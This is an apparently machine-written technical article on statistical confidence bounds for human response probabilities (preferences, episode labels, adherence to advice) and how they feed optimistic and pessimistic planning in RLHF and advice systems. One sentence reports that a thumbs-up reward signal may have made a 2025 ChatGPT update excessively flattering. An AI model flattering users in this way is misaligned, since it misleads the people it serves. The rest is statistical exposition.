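# Confidence bounds on human response probabilities and the value-function error they allow in optimistic and pessimistic planning

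## What is a response probability, and why does a planner need bounds on it?

A response probability is the chance that a person gives a particular response in a particular situation, such as the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another or that a driver takes the turn a navigation system suggests. Systems that learn from people estimate these probabilities by counting responses, then use the estimates to choose their next actions. The estimates always contain some error because the counts are finite and people do not answer the same question the same way each time. Confidence bounds, a tool from statistics, put a limit on the size of that error. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing sequences of actions to collect reward, provides ways to calculate how much a plan can lose because of the error.

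### The interaction loop

The system acts or asks a question, observes a person's response, updates its estimate of how people respond, and plans again. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this loop for a machine that advises a human player. The machine starts by assuming that the player always follows advice. It computes the best advice under that assumption, observes one game, records which advice the player took, revises its estimate of how the player responds, and computes the advice again.

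The loop is similar for a language model. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) draws one output from the current version of the model and one from the previous version, and receives a preference between them. It then refits its reward estimate to all the preferences so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and derives the next version.

The response is random in the sense that the system cannot predict it with certainty, even when the question is fixed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, asked ten participants to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. In 51 of 75 repeats (68%), they preferred the same response as before. If each judgment were an independent draw, with the same chance p of landing on the favoured response in every pair, two judgments would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and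 68% agreement would correspond to p = 0.8. This estimate is rough, because the sample is small and the pairs surely differed from one another, but it gives an idea of how uncertain a single answer can be.

One of the three kinds of response that recur in this literature is a comparison, in which the person sees two outputs and says which is better. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this case, which is the usual one in training language models on human feedback.

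Another response is a good/bad label on a whole episode. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, use the example of a robot that folds laundry. Scoring each arm movement is hard, but anyone can see at the end whether the clothes are folded. A chatbot's thumbs-up button yields a similar label, usually for a single reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the April 2025 update of the model behind ChatGPT added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which may have contributed to the update's excessive flattery. The developers of a production chatbot report in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that users often skip the button when the bot asks a clarifying question and press it when the final answer arrives. The probability of a "good" label therefore depends on when in the conversation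 the reply comes, as well as on how good it is.

The remaining kind of response is following or ignoring advice. Chen and colleagues call the probability that a person follows advice a in situation s the *adherence level*, θ(s, a). A single adherence level for people in general would hide differences between situations and between pieces of advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection, and looked at cases where a person's first judgment differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases, so they switched in about 20%.

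### Evidence about reward, or a cause of what happens next

When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the choice is evidence of how much the rater values each answer, but it does not make A any better. The system cannot observe the reward, which is the value the rater places on each answer, so it tries to infer it from these choices. Errors in the response probability then become errors in the system's objective.

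Advice is different because the person's response is part of the dynamics and helps determine the next situation. If a driver ignores a warning to brake, the car keeps moving. In Chen and colleagues' model, the person follows the machine's advice with probability θ. With probability 1 − θ, the person falls back on habit and chooses among the other actions in the usual proportions. Suppose a player normally moves up 50% of the time, down 30% and sharply up 20%. The machine advises "sharply up", and θ for that advice is 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is split between up and down in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives about 0.19 and 0.11. A planner with the wrong θ will predict the wrong probabilities for the next situation, even if its model of the person's goals is correct.

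The whole-episode label plays both roles. The system learns from it which kinds of episode people approve of, and in the set-up of Chatterji and colleagues the system's stated goal is also to collect as many "good" labels as possible. A person's response to advice can be evidence too, since a doctor who ignores a recommendation may know something the machine does not. Chen and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, in which the reward is separate from the person's decision to follow the advice and the person's habits stay fixed.

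### States, policies and values

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The game is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

The *state* is the current situation, here the cell the bird occupies. An *action* is what the system chooses in that state, such as advising "Up" or staying silent and leaving the move to the player. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "advise Down whenever a wall is straight ahead, otherwise say nothing". The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one episode. Every move takes the bird one column to the right, so a game on this map lasts at most 20 steps. The *value function*, V, gives the expected total reward from a state onward under a given policy. If each star counts for 1 and the bird will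 collect three more stars on average, the value of its state is 3.

Two further quantities measure how far a system falls short of the best policy. Suppose the best policy collects 10 stars per game on average, and a system learning to play uses policies worth 6, 8 and 9 in its first three games. Its *regret*, the total shortfall over the episodes of learning, is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If it stops there and returns the third policy, that policy's *suboptimality* is 1. Regret is the natural measure when the system learns by interacting with real people, since every poor episode affects them, and suboptimality is the natural measure when the data already exist and only the final policy will be used with people.

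These definitions also cover the other kinds of response. In the simplest case that Zhu and colleagues treat, the state is a prompt, the action is the answer, and the horizon is 1. In the label setting, an episode's reward is 1 if the person labels it "good" and 0 if they label it "bad", so a policy's value is the probability that the person approves.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to a hidden reward, the system needs a rule that connects them. Nearly all the work on language models uses the one that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

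P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and the logistic function σ is the *link function*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every reward changes no response probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

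The logistic formula is an assumption about people, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The person perceives r(A) and r(B), each with a random error added, and picks whichever looks larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. A different error distribution would give a different link function.

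The assumption has implications that may be false. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time, but real people may not. Groups can depart from the model even further. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C; a second ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, a cycle that no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

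The general shape has some support. In the repeated judgments described above, people who had called one response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases, against 17 of 29 for "slightly better", as one would expect if the probability rises with the difference in reward. But such figures cannot show whether any reward underlies the choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They point out that a person with no opinion, or one who reacts to wording or presentation order, can also give varying answers, and that a model of this type does not distinguish these cases.

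### Seventy out of a hundred

The running example is a system that has collected 100 responses, 70 of which are "yes". "Yes" could mean that the person preferred output A to output B, in which case the Bradley–Terry model converts the observed 0.7 into a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. It could also mean that the person followed a certain piece of advice in a certain state, in which case 0.7 is an estimate of the adherence level θ. The statistics of the count are the same in both cases, but the planner uses the number differently.

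The figure 0.7 is a *point estimate*, a single best guess, and the true probability could easily be different. If it were 0.75, a sample of 100 would contain 70 or fewer "yes" responses about one time in seven. If it were 0.6, a sample of 100 would contain 70 or more about one time in forty.

Such differences can change a planner's decision. Suppose that advice earns a reward of 10 if the person follows it and 0 otherwise, while silence always earns 6.5. Advice has an expected reward of 7 at θ = 0.7, so the system should give it, but only 6 at θ = 0.6, so the system should stay silent. The point estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since seven "yes" responses out of ten would give 0.7 too.

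Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner searches for the option that looks best, and an option can look best through luck. If people follow each of 20 pieces of advice with probability 0.5, and each piece is tried ten times, the chance that at least one is followed eight or more times is about two in three. When that happens, a planner that uses the point estimates will pick a piece of advice with an estimated adherence of at least 0.8, although the true probability is 0.5. More data of the wrong kind may not help. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which acting on the best-fitting reward leaves an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

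### Upper and lower bounds, and what δ refers to

From the same data, the system can compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U, chosen so that the chance that the true probability falls outside them is at most δ, a small number. Hoeffding's inequality is one of several ways to compute such bounds. For a response seen 70 times out of 100, it gives bounds of roughly 0.56 and 0.84 at δ = 0.05. The *width*, which is the distance from the estimate of 0.70 to either bound, is about 0.14.

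δ describes uncertainty from the data, not the person's variability, which is already in the response probability. Someone who follows advice 70% of the time will ignore it 30% of the time, however much data the system gathers. Suppose many teams each collect 100 responses from the same source and compute their own bounds. Their counts will vary, and so will their intervals, but in the long run at most a fraction δ of the intervals will miss the true probability. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and stresses that the confidence percentage applies to the procedure. Any one interval, such as 0.56 to 0.84, either contains the true value or does not.

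The percentage also holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct (*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). In the running example, the assumptions include that the 100 responses are independent and all have the same probability of "yes". A planner usually relies on bounds for many situations at once, so δ has to cover the chance that at least one of them is wrong.

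### Planning on the high side or the low side

Once the planner has bounds, it must still choose whether to act on the lower or the upper one. The *confidence set* contains the parameter values that the data have not ruled out at failure probability δ. In the example, it contains every θ from 0.56 to 0.84.

*Optimistic planning* chooses the policy that is best under the most favourable model in that set. It suits a system that is still learning, because when an estimate is too high, acting on it produces responses that will correct it.

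*Pessimistic planning* chooses the policy whose worst-case value over the set is highest. It suits a system that must commit to one policy on the data it already has and can't discover without significant loss that an estimate was too high.

In the example, giving the advice is worth between 5.6 and 8.4, while staying silent is certain to be worth 6.5. The optimistic planner gives the advice and learns from what the person does, while the pessimistic planner stays silent.

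An algorithm can use both upper and lower bounds. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) consider recommendations to drivers who may not comply, such as a target acceleration when following another car. Their algorithm learns from stored records of past responses. In each round, it queries the records about the recommendation whose performance has the highest upper bound, and saves that recommendation's lower bound at the time. After the last round, it returns the recommendation with the highest saved lower bound.

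## How is one response probability bounded from counted answers?

We code each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and assume that the n answers are independent, each with the same probability p of being "yes". The share of "yes" answers, p̂, then equals p on average. To build a confidence interval around p̂, we need to bound the probability that p̂ is far from p. Because p is unknown, the bound must hold for every possible value of p.

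### The Hoeffding interval

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit. Jamieson and Jain (2026) derive it in their lecture notes, *Interactive Machine Learning*. Let D be the sum of the differences between each answer and p. For any λ > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(λD) is at least e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given positive value is at most its average divided by that value. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least ε is therefore at most e^(−λnε) times the average of e^(λD).

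Because the answers are independent, that average is a product of n averages, one per answer. Hoeffding's lemma caps each of them at e^(λ²/8), for any variable whose possible values span a range of length 1. The chance is therefore at most exp(−λnε + nλ²/8). Setting λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible, which leaves

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for p̂ falling short of p by ε. Adding the two chances, setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

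ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example (70 of 100, δ = 0.05), ln 40 is about 3.69 and the half-width is 0.136, so the interval is 0.564 to 0.836.

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers, but cutting δ by a factor of 100, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens the interval by only half, to ±0.204, with the same number of answers.

The margin doesn't depend on p̂, so 97 "yes" answers out of 100 get the same ±0.136, which gives an interval from 0.834 to 1 after cutting off values above 1. This interval is wider than necessary. If p were 0.85, which lies inside it, a sample of 100 would contain 97 or more "yes" answers about once in 11,000 tries. The extra width comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which uses the largest possible variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, 1/4. The variance of a yes/no answer is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only at p = 0.5. It is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and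 0.029 at p = 0.97.

### Intervals that adapt to the variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from Bennett's inequality, in which the main term of the width is proportional to the standard deviation. If someone knew the variance to be 0.029, the half-width for 100 answers would be about 0.059. Nobody does know it, because it depends on p. Maurer and Pontil therefore replace it with the sample variance V, which for yes/no answers is p̂(1 − p̂)·n/(n − 1), and pay for the substitution with a larger second term. Their bound covers one side. Giving each side δ/2 turns it into an interval with half-width

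√( 2V ln(4/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first term shrinks like 1/√n and is zero if all the answers agree. The second shrinks faster, like 1/n, but is large in small samples. At n = 100 it is 0.103, whatever the answers were.

Another way to remove the slack is to skip Hoeffding's lemma and use the exact average of e^(λD) for a yes/no answer. The optimised bound then contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it for two yes/no probabilities as

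KL(p̂ ‖ p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

The interval consists of every p for which n·KL(p̂ ‖ p) is at most ln(2/δ). It never extends beyond the Hoeffding interval, because KL(p̂ ‖ p) is at least 2(p̂ − p)².

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is calculated from the binomial formula rather than from an inequality that bounds the tails. Its lower end is the p at which 70 or more "yes" answers would have probability δ/2, and its upper end is the p at which 70 or fewer would have probability δ/2. A computer can solve for both ends.

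| Interval at δ = 0.05 | 70 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.564 to 0.836 | 0.834 to 1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.460 to 0.940 | 0.816 to 1 |
| KL-based | 0.568 to 0.813 | 0.900 to 0.996 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.600 to 0.788 | 0.915 to 0.994 |

The last two intervals are much narrower for 97 than for 70. The empirical Bernstein interval is designed to exploit low variance, but it is the widest in both columns because 100 answers are too few to make its second term small. With 97% "yes" answers, it becomes narrower than Hoeffding's interval at about 150 answers, and at 1,000 its half-width is 0.026 against Hoeffding's 0.043. With 70%, it needs tens of millions of answers to become narrower, since the variance of 0.21 is already close to the worst case. For a single yes/no probability and a number of answers fixed in advance, there is little reason to prefer Hoeffding or empirical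 Bernstein to the exact interval, except that their formulas are convenient. This matters in proofs, where the width has to pass through many further steps. The Bernstein form also applies to quantities that are not yes/no.

### Many intervals at once

The *union bound* is the usual way to make δ cover all of a planner's intervals together. Under this bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total at δ, the planner can divide δ equally among the intervals.

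The Flappy Bird test of Chen and colleagues has 140 states and three possible pieces of advice. If the system updates its intervals after each of 1,000 games, it relies on 140 × 3 × 1,000 = 420,000 intervals. Replacing δ = 0.05 with 0.05/420,000 in the Hoeffding formula raises the half-width for 100 answers from 0.136 to 0.288, and the interval for 70 "yes" answers becomes 0.412 to 0.988. The increase is modest for 420,000 simultaneous guarantees because that number enters the formula only through a logarithm, but an interval this wide gives little information about whether a person usually follows the advice.

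Proofs often divide δ by a much larger number. In one analysis, Chen, Chi and colleagues divide it by 100·S²A²H²K², where S, A, H and K are the numbers of states, actions, steps and episodes. With a horizon of 20, the divisor for the same game is about 7 × 10¹⁵, which would make the Hoeffding half-width for 100 answers 0.448. They describe the choice as a technical convenience, not a practical recommendation.

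### Answers that the learner chose to collect

The derivation of Hoeffding's inequality treated n as fixed, but in the interaction loop n is random because the learner uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. It gives advice more often when that advice seems to work, and drops advice that people ignore.

Suppose a person follows a piece of advice with probability 0.5, and the learner stops giving it after the first refusal. If the learner gave the advice k times, the data are k − 1 acceptances followed by one refusal, so the estimate is (k − 1)/k. Over many such runs, the estimate averages 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, well below the true 0.5. It is too low only because the learner always stops right after a refusal.

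Knowing the count also changes the distribution of the answers. If the learner gave the advice 12 times, the estimate is 11/12, or 0.917, and the ordinary 95% Hoeffding interval starts at 0.525, so it always misses the true probability. The interval is still reliable over all runs, because counts of 12 or more occur only once in 2,048 runs, but its guarantee does not hold *given* the count.

Repeated checking weakens the guarantee over all runs when the interval was designed for one look at the end. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem in A/B tests, online experiments in which a company compares two versions of a page. Analysts often use such intervals while watching the results continuously. In the paper's 10,000 simulated runs, the chance that such an interval had missed the true mean at least once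 grew as data accumulated. A learner that keeps asking until the interval excludes the true value is certain to stop eventually, although it may take a very long time.

### Martingales and a union over counts

As long as p stays the same, the person's next answer is "yes" with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier or why the learner gave this advice. The difference between each answer and p therefore has an expected value of zero given the past. The running sum of these differences is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given the past, is its current value.

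The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sums. In the version that Chen, Chi and colleagues state, such a sum of n terms, each at most 1 in absolute value, stays within √(2n ln(2/δ)) of zero with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by n gives a half-width of 0.272 for 100 answers, twice Hoeffding's. The doubling is avoidable because this version allows each term to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, while an answer minus p spans a range of length 1. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to each answer given the past brings the half-width back to 0.136. Freedman's inequality extends Bernstein's to the same sums, using the variance of each answer given the past in place of the ordinary variance.

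These inequalities don't require independence, but they still require a fixed number of terms. We can handle the random count by imagining, for each state and piece of advice, an endless list of answers drawn in advance with probability p. The learner reads the next entry whenever it gives that advice in that state. It controls how many entries it reads but cannot influence their values. For any fixed k, the first k entries are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality or any of the intervals in the table applies to them. A union bound over every possible k then covers the actual count.

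In Flappy Bird the bird never returns to a cell within a game, so no count can exceed 1,000 in 1,000 games. The union bound over counts therefore covers the same 420,000 cases as the union bound over games, and the half-width of 0.288 is valid for data the learner chose. In a task where the same state could recur at all 20 steps, counts could reach 20,000, and the half-width would be 0.313.

The bound doesn't require a known maximum count. The planner can give the k-th count a share δ/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to δ over all k. Dividing each share equally among the 420 combinations of state and advice gives ±0.308 at 100 answers, with no limit on the number of games.

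### Time-uniform intervals

A union bound over counts is wasteful because it gives each count its own share of δ, even though the average of the first 100 answers is almost the same as the average of the first 101. A *confidence sequence* avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain p. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the key difference from ordinary intervals as moving "for all t" inside the probability statement. Howard and colleagues prove that this guarantee is equivalent to having a valid interval at any random time, including a time the learner picks after seeing the data.

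Jamieson and Jain build a confidence sequence from the exponential used in Hoeffding's proof. For n yes/no answers, let M = exp(λD − nλ²/8). By Hoeffding's lemma, the expected next value of M, given the past, is at most its current value. Since M is also positive and starts at 1, a maximal inequality shows that its probability of *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This inequality replaces Markov's, which applies only at a single value of n.

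Any one λ gives a limit that is tight near one sample size and loose elsewhere. Averaging M over many values of λ, weighted by a bell curve, preserves the property and gives a limit that works reasonably well at all sizes. Jamieson and Jain carry out the calculation for coin flips scored −1 and 1. Rescaled to answers scored 0 and 1, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n,

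|p̂ − p| ≤ √( (n + 1) · ln(√(n + 1)/δ) / (2n²) ).

At n = 100 and δ = 0.05 the half-width is 0.164, so the interval in the running example is 0.536 to 0.864. This is about 20% wider than an interval for a fixed number of answers, but it remains valid if the learner checks it after every answer and stops at any time. Dividing δ among the 420 combinations of state and advice gives ±0.239, which is narrower than the ±0.288 from the union bound over counts, and the guarantee holds for any number of answers.

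Another confidence sequence, from Howard and colleagues, has a closed formula and a width that shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), the fastest possible rate. For yes/no answers it gives ±0.200 at n = 100, and it becomes narrower than the bell-curve version only after about 300,000 answers. They recommend using it only when a simple formula is essential. One of their numerically computed sequences stays within a factor of two of the ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in n.

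### The adherence confidence set

Chen and colleagues need an upper bound on the adherence level θ for every state and piece of advice after every episode, because their planner acts on it. They take the largest θ that meets three conditions at once. Write θ̂ for the observed share of followed advice, n for the number of times the machine has given it, T for the number of episodes, and L for ln(12SAT/δ). The conditions are:

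- a Hoeffding condition, |θ − θ̂| ≤ 2√(L/n)
- an empirical Bernstein condition, |θ − θ̂| ≤ √(2θ̂(1 − θ̂)L/n) + 7L/(3n − 1)
- a variance condition, which keeps √(θ(1 − θ)) within a margin of √(θ̂(1 − θ̂))

Intersecting conditions is sound because, if each fails for the true θ with some small probability, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of those probabilities. The planner can then use whichever condition is tightest at the current count.

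The printed formulas, however, are inconsistent with one another and with the standard inequalities. The margin in the variance condition is 2 ln(SAT/δ)/(n − 1) in the definition of the set, the square root of that quantity in the formula for the upper bound, and √(2 ln(12SAT)/n), without δ, in the proof. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound on the standard deviation with the margin √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)), so the margin should include the square root. Without it, the margin shrinks too fast, and with enough data the set would exclude the true θ more often than it should.

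The upper-bound formula has a sign error as well. If √(θ(1 − θ)) is at least c, then θ is at most (1 + √(1 − 4c²))/2. The appendix has a plus sign before 4c², which makes the limit at least 1, so the condition has no effect. In the proof, the Bernstein step divides by √n under the root where the standard inequality divides by n. The 3n − 1 in the second condition should be 3(n − 1), which hardly matters.

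The Hoeffding condition is correct but about 2.8 times as wide as necessary for the same L. With 1,000 games and δ = 0.05, L is about 18.4. For 70 acceptances out of 100, the Hoeffding condition allows ±0.859 and the second condition ±0.710, so the upper bound is still 1, where the algorithm started. At the same acceptance rate, the upper bound from the printed formula first drops below 1 after about 306 answers, while the time-uniform interval gives an upper bound of 0.939 after 100.

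L depends on T, the number of episodes, so the user must fix T before the first episode. Chen and colleagues explain that they need a union bound over all T episodes because their algorithm updates its estimates after each one. Using a confidence sequence, or splitting δ into shares δ/(k(k + 1)), would remove the need to fix T in advance.

The proof has another gap, in how it handles the counts. The machine chooses when to give a piece of advice based on earlier answers, so conditioning on how many times, and at which episodes and steps, it gave that advice can change the expected average of the answers. The proof conditions on all of these but still takes the expected average to be θ, then applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. In the example of the learner that stops at the first refusal, the expected average given a count of 12 is 0.917, not 0.5.

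A careful proof would instead fix k, bound the average of the first k answers with the list argument or a martingale inequality, and take a union bound over all k up to HT, the largest count possible in T episodes of H steps. The result still holds, with slightly different constants. The Hoeffding condition holds as printed because its extra width more than covers the additional terms. The Bernstein condition needs 48SAHT instead of 12SAT inside the logarithm. A factor of 4 in this change accounts for the two-sided form of Maurer and Pontil's bound. With H = 20, the change adds about 4.4 to L. Flappy Bird doesn't need the factor H, because no cell can come up twice in one game.

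## How do answers in some situations bound the probability in others?

Counting works for Flappy Bird because the same 420 combinations of state and advice keep coming up, but it fails for a language model, where almost every prompt and pair of answers is new. Counting gives no information about a comparison that nobody has judged. After a single judgment, the Hoeffding half-width is 1.36 at δ = 0.05, so the interval still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

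A shared model lets answers to one question count as evidence about another. For example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts how A compares with C from comparisons of A with B and of B with C. Zhu and colleagues note that this works whenever a chain of comparisons connects the answers. No comparisons connect a newly written answer to the others, so the model also has to describe answers by their features, such as accuracy or warmth, and assume that reward depends on those features in the same way in every situation.

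### From comparisons to an ellipsoid

The simplest assumption is that reward is a weighted sum, r = w·φ, where φ is a list of d numbers describing an answer to a prompt and w is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, φ is usually the output of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, and Zhu and colleagues treat φ as fixed.

Let x be the difference between the features of two answers. The probability that a person prefers the first is then σ(w·x). The *likelihood* of w is the probability that the model with weights w assigns to all the observed answers. Its negative logarithm is

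ℒ(w) = −Σ [ y ln σ(w·x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(w·x)) ],

where the sum runs over the comparisons and y is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The *maximum-likelihood estimate*, ŵ, is the w that minimises ℒ among all those of length at most B. Because ℒ is convex (bowl-shaped), a computer can find the minimum reliably.

How close ŵ comes to the true w depends on which comparisons the data contain. The *data covariance*, Σ_D, is the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the n comparisons. For any error v in the weights, vᵀΣ_D v is the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over those comparisons. Write ‖v‖_D for its square root. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

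‖ŵ − w‖_D ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

L is the greatest length (norm) of a feature list φ, B is the greatest length allowed for w, and C is a constant that the lemma leaves unspecified. The curvature constant γ is the slope of the logistic function at LB, which is its smallest slope between −LB and LB. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around ŵ that is narrower in the directions that the comparisons cover well.

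The proof bounds the distance between the true weights and the minimum of ℒ/n by dividing the size of the gradient at the true weights by the curvature. That gradient is an average of terms that each have mean zero, because each is x times the gap between a response probability and the answer. Its size, measured on a scale set by Σ_D, is of order √(d/n). The curvature is at least γΣ_D, since the logistic function has slope at least γ.

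The printed γ is too large. Two feature lists of length L can differ by 2L, so the proof uses 2LB instead of LB. This change lowers γ from 0.197 to 0.105 at LB = 1, and from 0.045 to 0.0025 at LB = 3.

If the comparisons never vary in some direction, Σ_D has no inverse. The full lemma therefore adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to Σ_D and a term λB² under the root. This keeps the formula finite, but the ellipsoid still extends at least C·B from its centre in the uncovered direction. Up to the constant C, the bound in that direction is no tighter than the one the analysis assumed at the start.

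### A two-feature example

To get numbers, one needs an explicit constant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give one for linear rewards. With λ = 0, their bound on ‖ŵ − w‖_D is

(1/γ) √( (d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n ),

where γ is the smallest slope over the comparisons in the data. As with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, tightening the proof with Hoeffding's lemma halves the bound.

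Suppose each answer has a score for accuracy and a score for warmth, and there are 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them, the answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, and people prefer the more accurate answer 60% of the time. In the other 100, the answers differ only by one unit of warmth, and people prefer the warmer answer 70% of the time. Because no comparison mixes the two features, the estimate converts each share into a reward difference separately, which gives ŵ = (0.405, 0.847). Σ_D has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.197 and the radius of the ellipsoid is 0.098.

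For a new comparison with feature difference x, the estimated reward difference ŵ·x is off by at most the radius times √(xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x). This gives an interval for the true reward difference, and applying σ to its endpoints gives an interval for the response probability.

| Difference in accuracy and warmth | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
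| 0 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.86 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.90 |

Nobody has judged a comparison like the second or the fourth. The second still gets a narrow interval because its options differ mostly in accuracy. The fourth depends on the weight for warmth, and only 100 answers in the data bear on that weight. Another million comparisons of accuracy would not narrow the interval for warmth.

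The Hoeffding interval for 70 out of 100 was 0.564 to 0.836, so for warmth alone the ellipsoid gives a wider interval than counting does, because it uses the smallest slope everywhere and covers every direction at once. In return, a single δ covers all possible comparisons, and even a table with a million rows would need no union bound. The ellipsoid's upper end of 0.86 adds no information if w has length at most 1, because the weight for warmth is then at most 1 and the probability at most 0.73. That limit comes from the assumption about B, not from the data.

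The ellipsoid can require many comparisons when the dimension d is large. With 4,096 features, a plausible width for the last layer of a language model, keeping the radius at 0.098 would take about 2.9 million comparisons.

### When the learner chooses the comparisons

The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues takes the list of comparisons as given and the answers as independent. Neither holds if the learner picks each comparison after seeing earlier answers. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, provide a set that is valid in this case and at every sample size. It contains every w of length at most B for which

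ℒ(w) ≤ ℒ(ŵ) + β², with β² = ln(1/δ) + d ln(max(e, 2eBK/d)).

K limits how fast ℒ can change with w. For n yes/no answers and feature differences of length at most 1, K is at most (1 + B/2)n.

The derivation resembles that of the bell-curve confidence sequence. For any fixed wrong weights, the probability they give to the observed answers, divided by the probability the true weights give, is a martingale that starts at 1, so the same maximal inequality applies. The learner does not know ŵ in advance, so Lee and colleagues average this ratio over all allowed weights. A copy of the allowed region shrunk by a factor c and placed near ŵ fills a fraction c^d of the volume, which adds d ln(1/c) to the bound on the logarithmic scale. A smaller c makes this term larger but keeps ℒ closer to its minimum, and choosing c to balance the two effects gives the second term of β².

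When all the comparisons are the same, the condition reduces to n·KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ β², which is the KL-based interval with a larger threshold. In the two-feature example, β² is 24.2 and the interval for warmth is 0.36 to 0.93 before the limit on w narrows it. This is wider than the ellipsoid's interval of 0.47 to 0.86, but the learner can check it after every answer.

The ranking changes if the true weights might be larger. With B = 3, the smallest slope falls to 0.045 and the ellipsoid now allows every weight for warmth between −3 and 3. The likelihood set grows only slightly, to a range of 0.34 to 0.94, because β² depends on B through a logarithm, while 1/γ grows exponentially with B. Lee and colleagues removed an extra factor of B from the threshold used in earlier likelihood sets for yes/no answers.

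The theorem covers all *generalized linear models*, a family that also includes models of event counts and of numerical ratings with normally distributed errors. It can also apply to advice if x describes a state and a piece of advice, and σ(w·x) represents the adherence level. A driver's responses at one junction then give information about the driver's adherence at other junctions.

Finding the highest reward in a likelihood set requires solving an optimisation problem for each candidate, so some methods replace the set with an ellipsoid that contains it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this for comparisons of whole episodes, where x is the difference between two sums of features over time. The width of its ellipsoid grows like √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope, while the width of Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid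 grows like κ. The 2025 proof omits a factor of ½ from a Taylor expansion, so 2κ should replace κ in the squared radius. With that correction and the values of β² from the example, the radius is 0.16 at B = 1 and 0.35 at B = 3, compared with 0.10 and 0.43 for the fixed-data ellipsoid.

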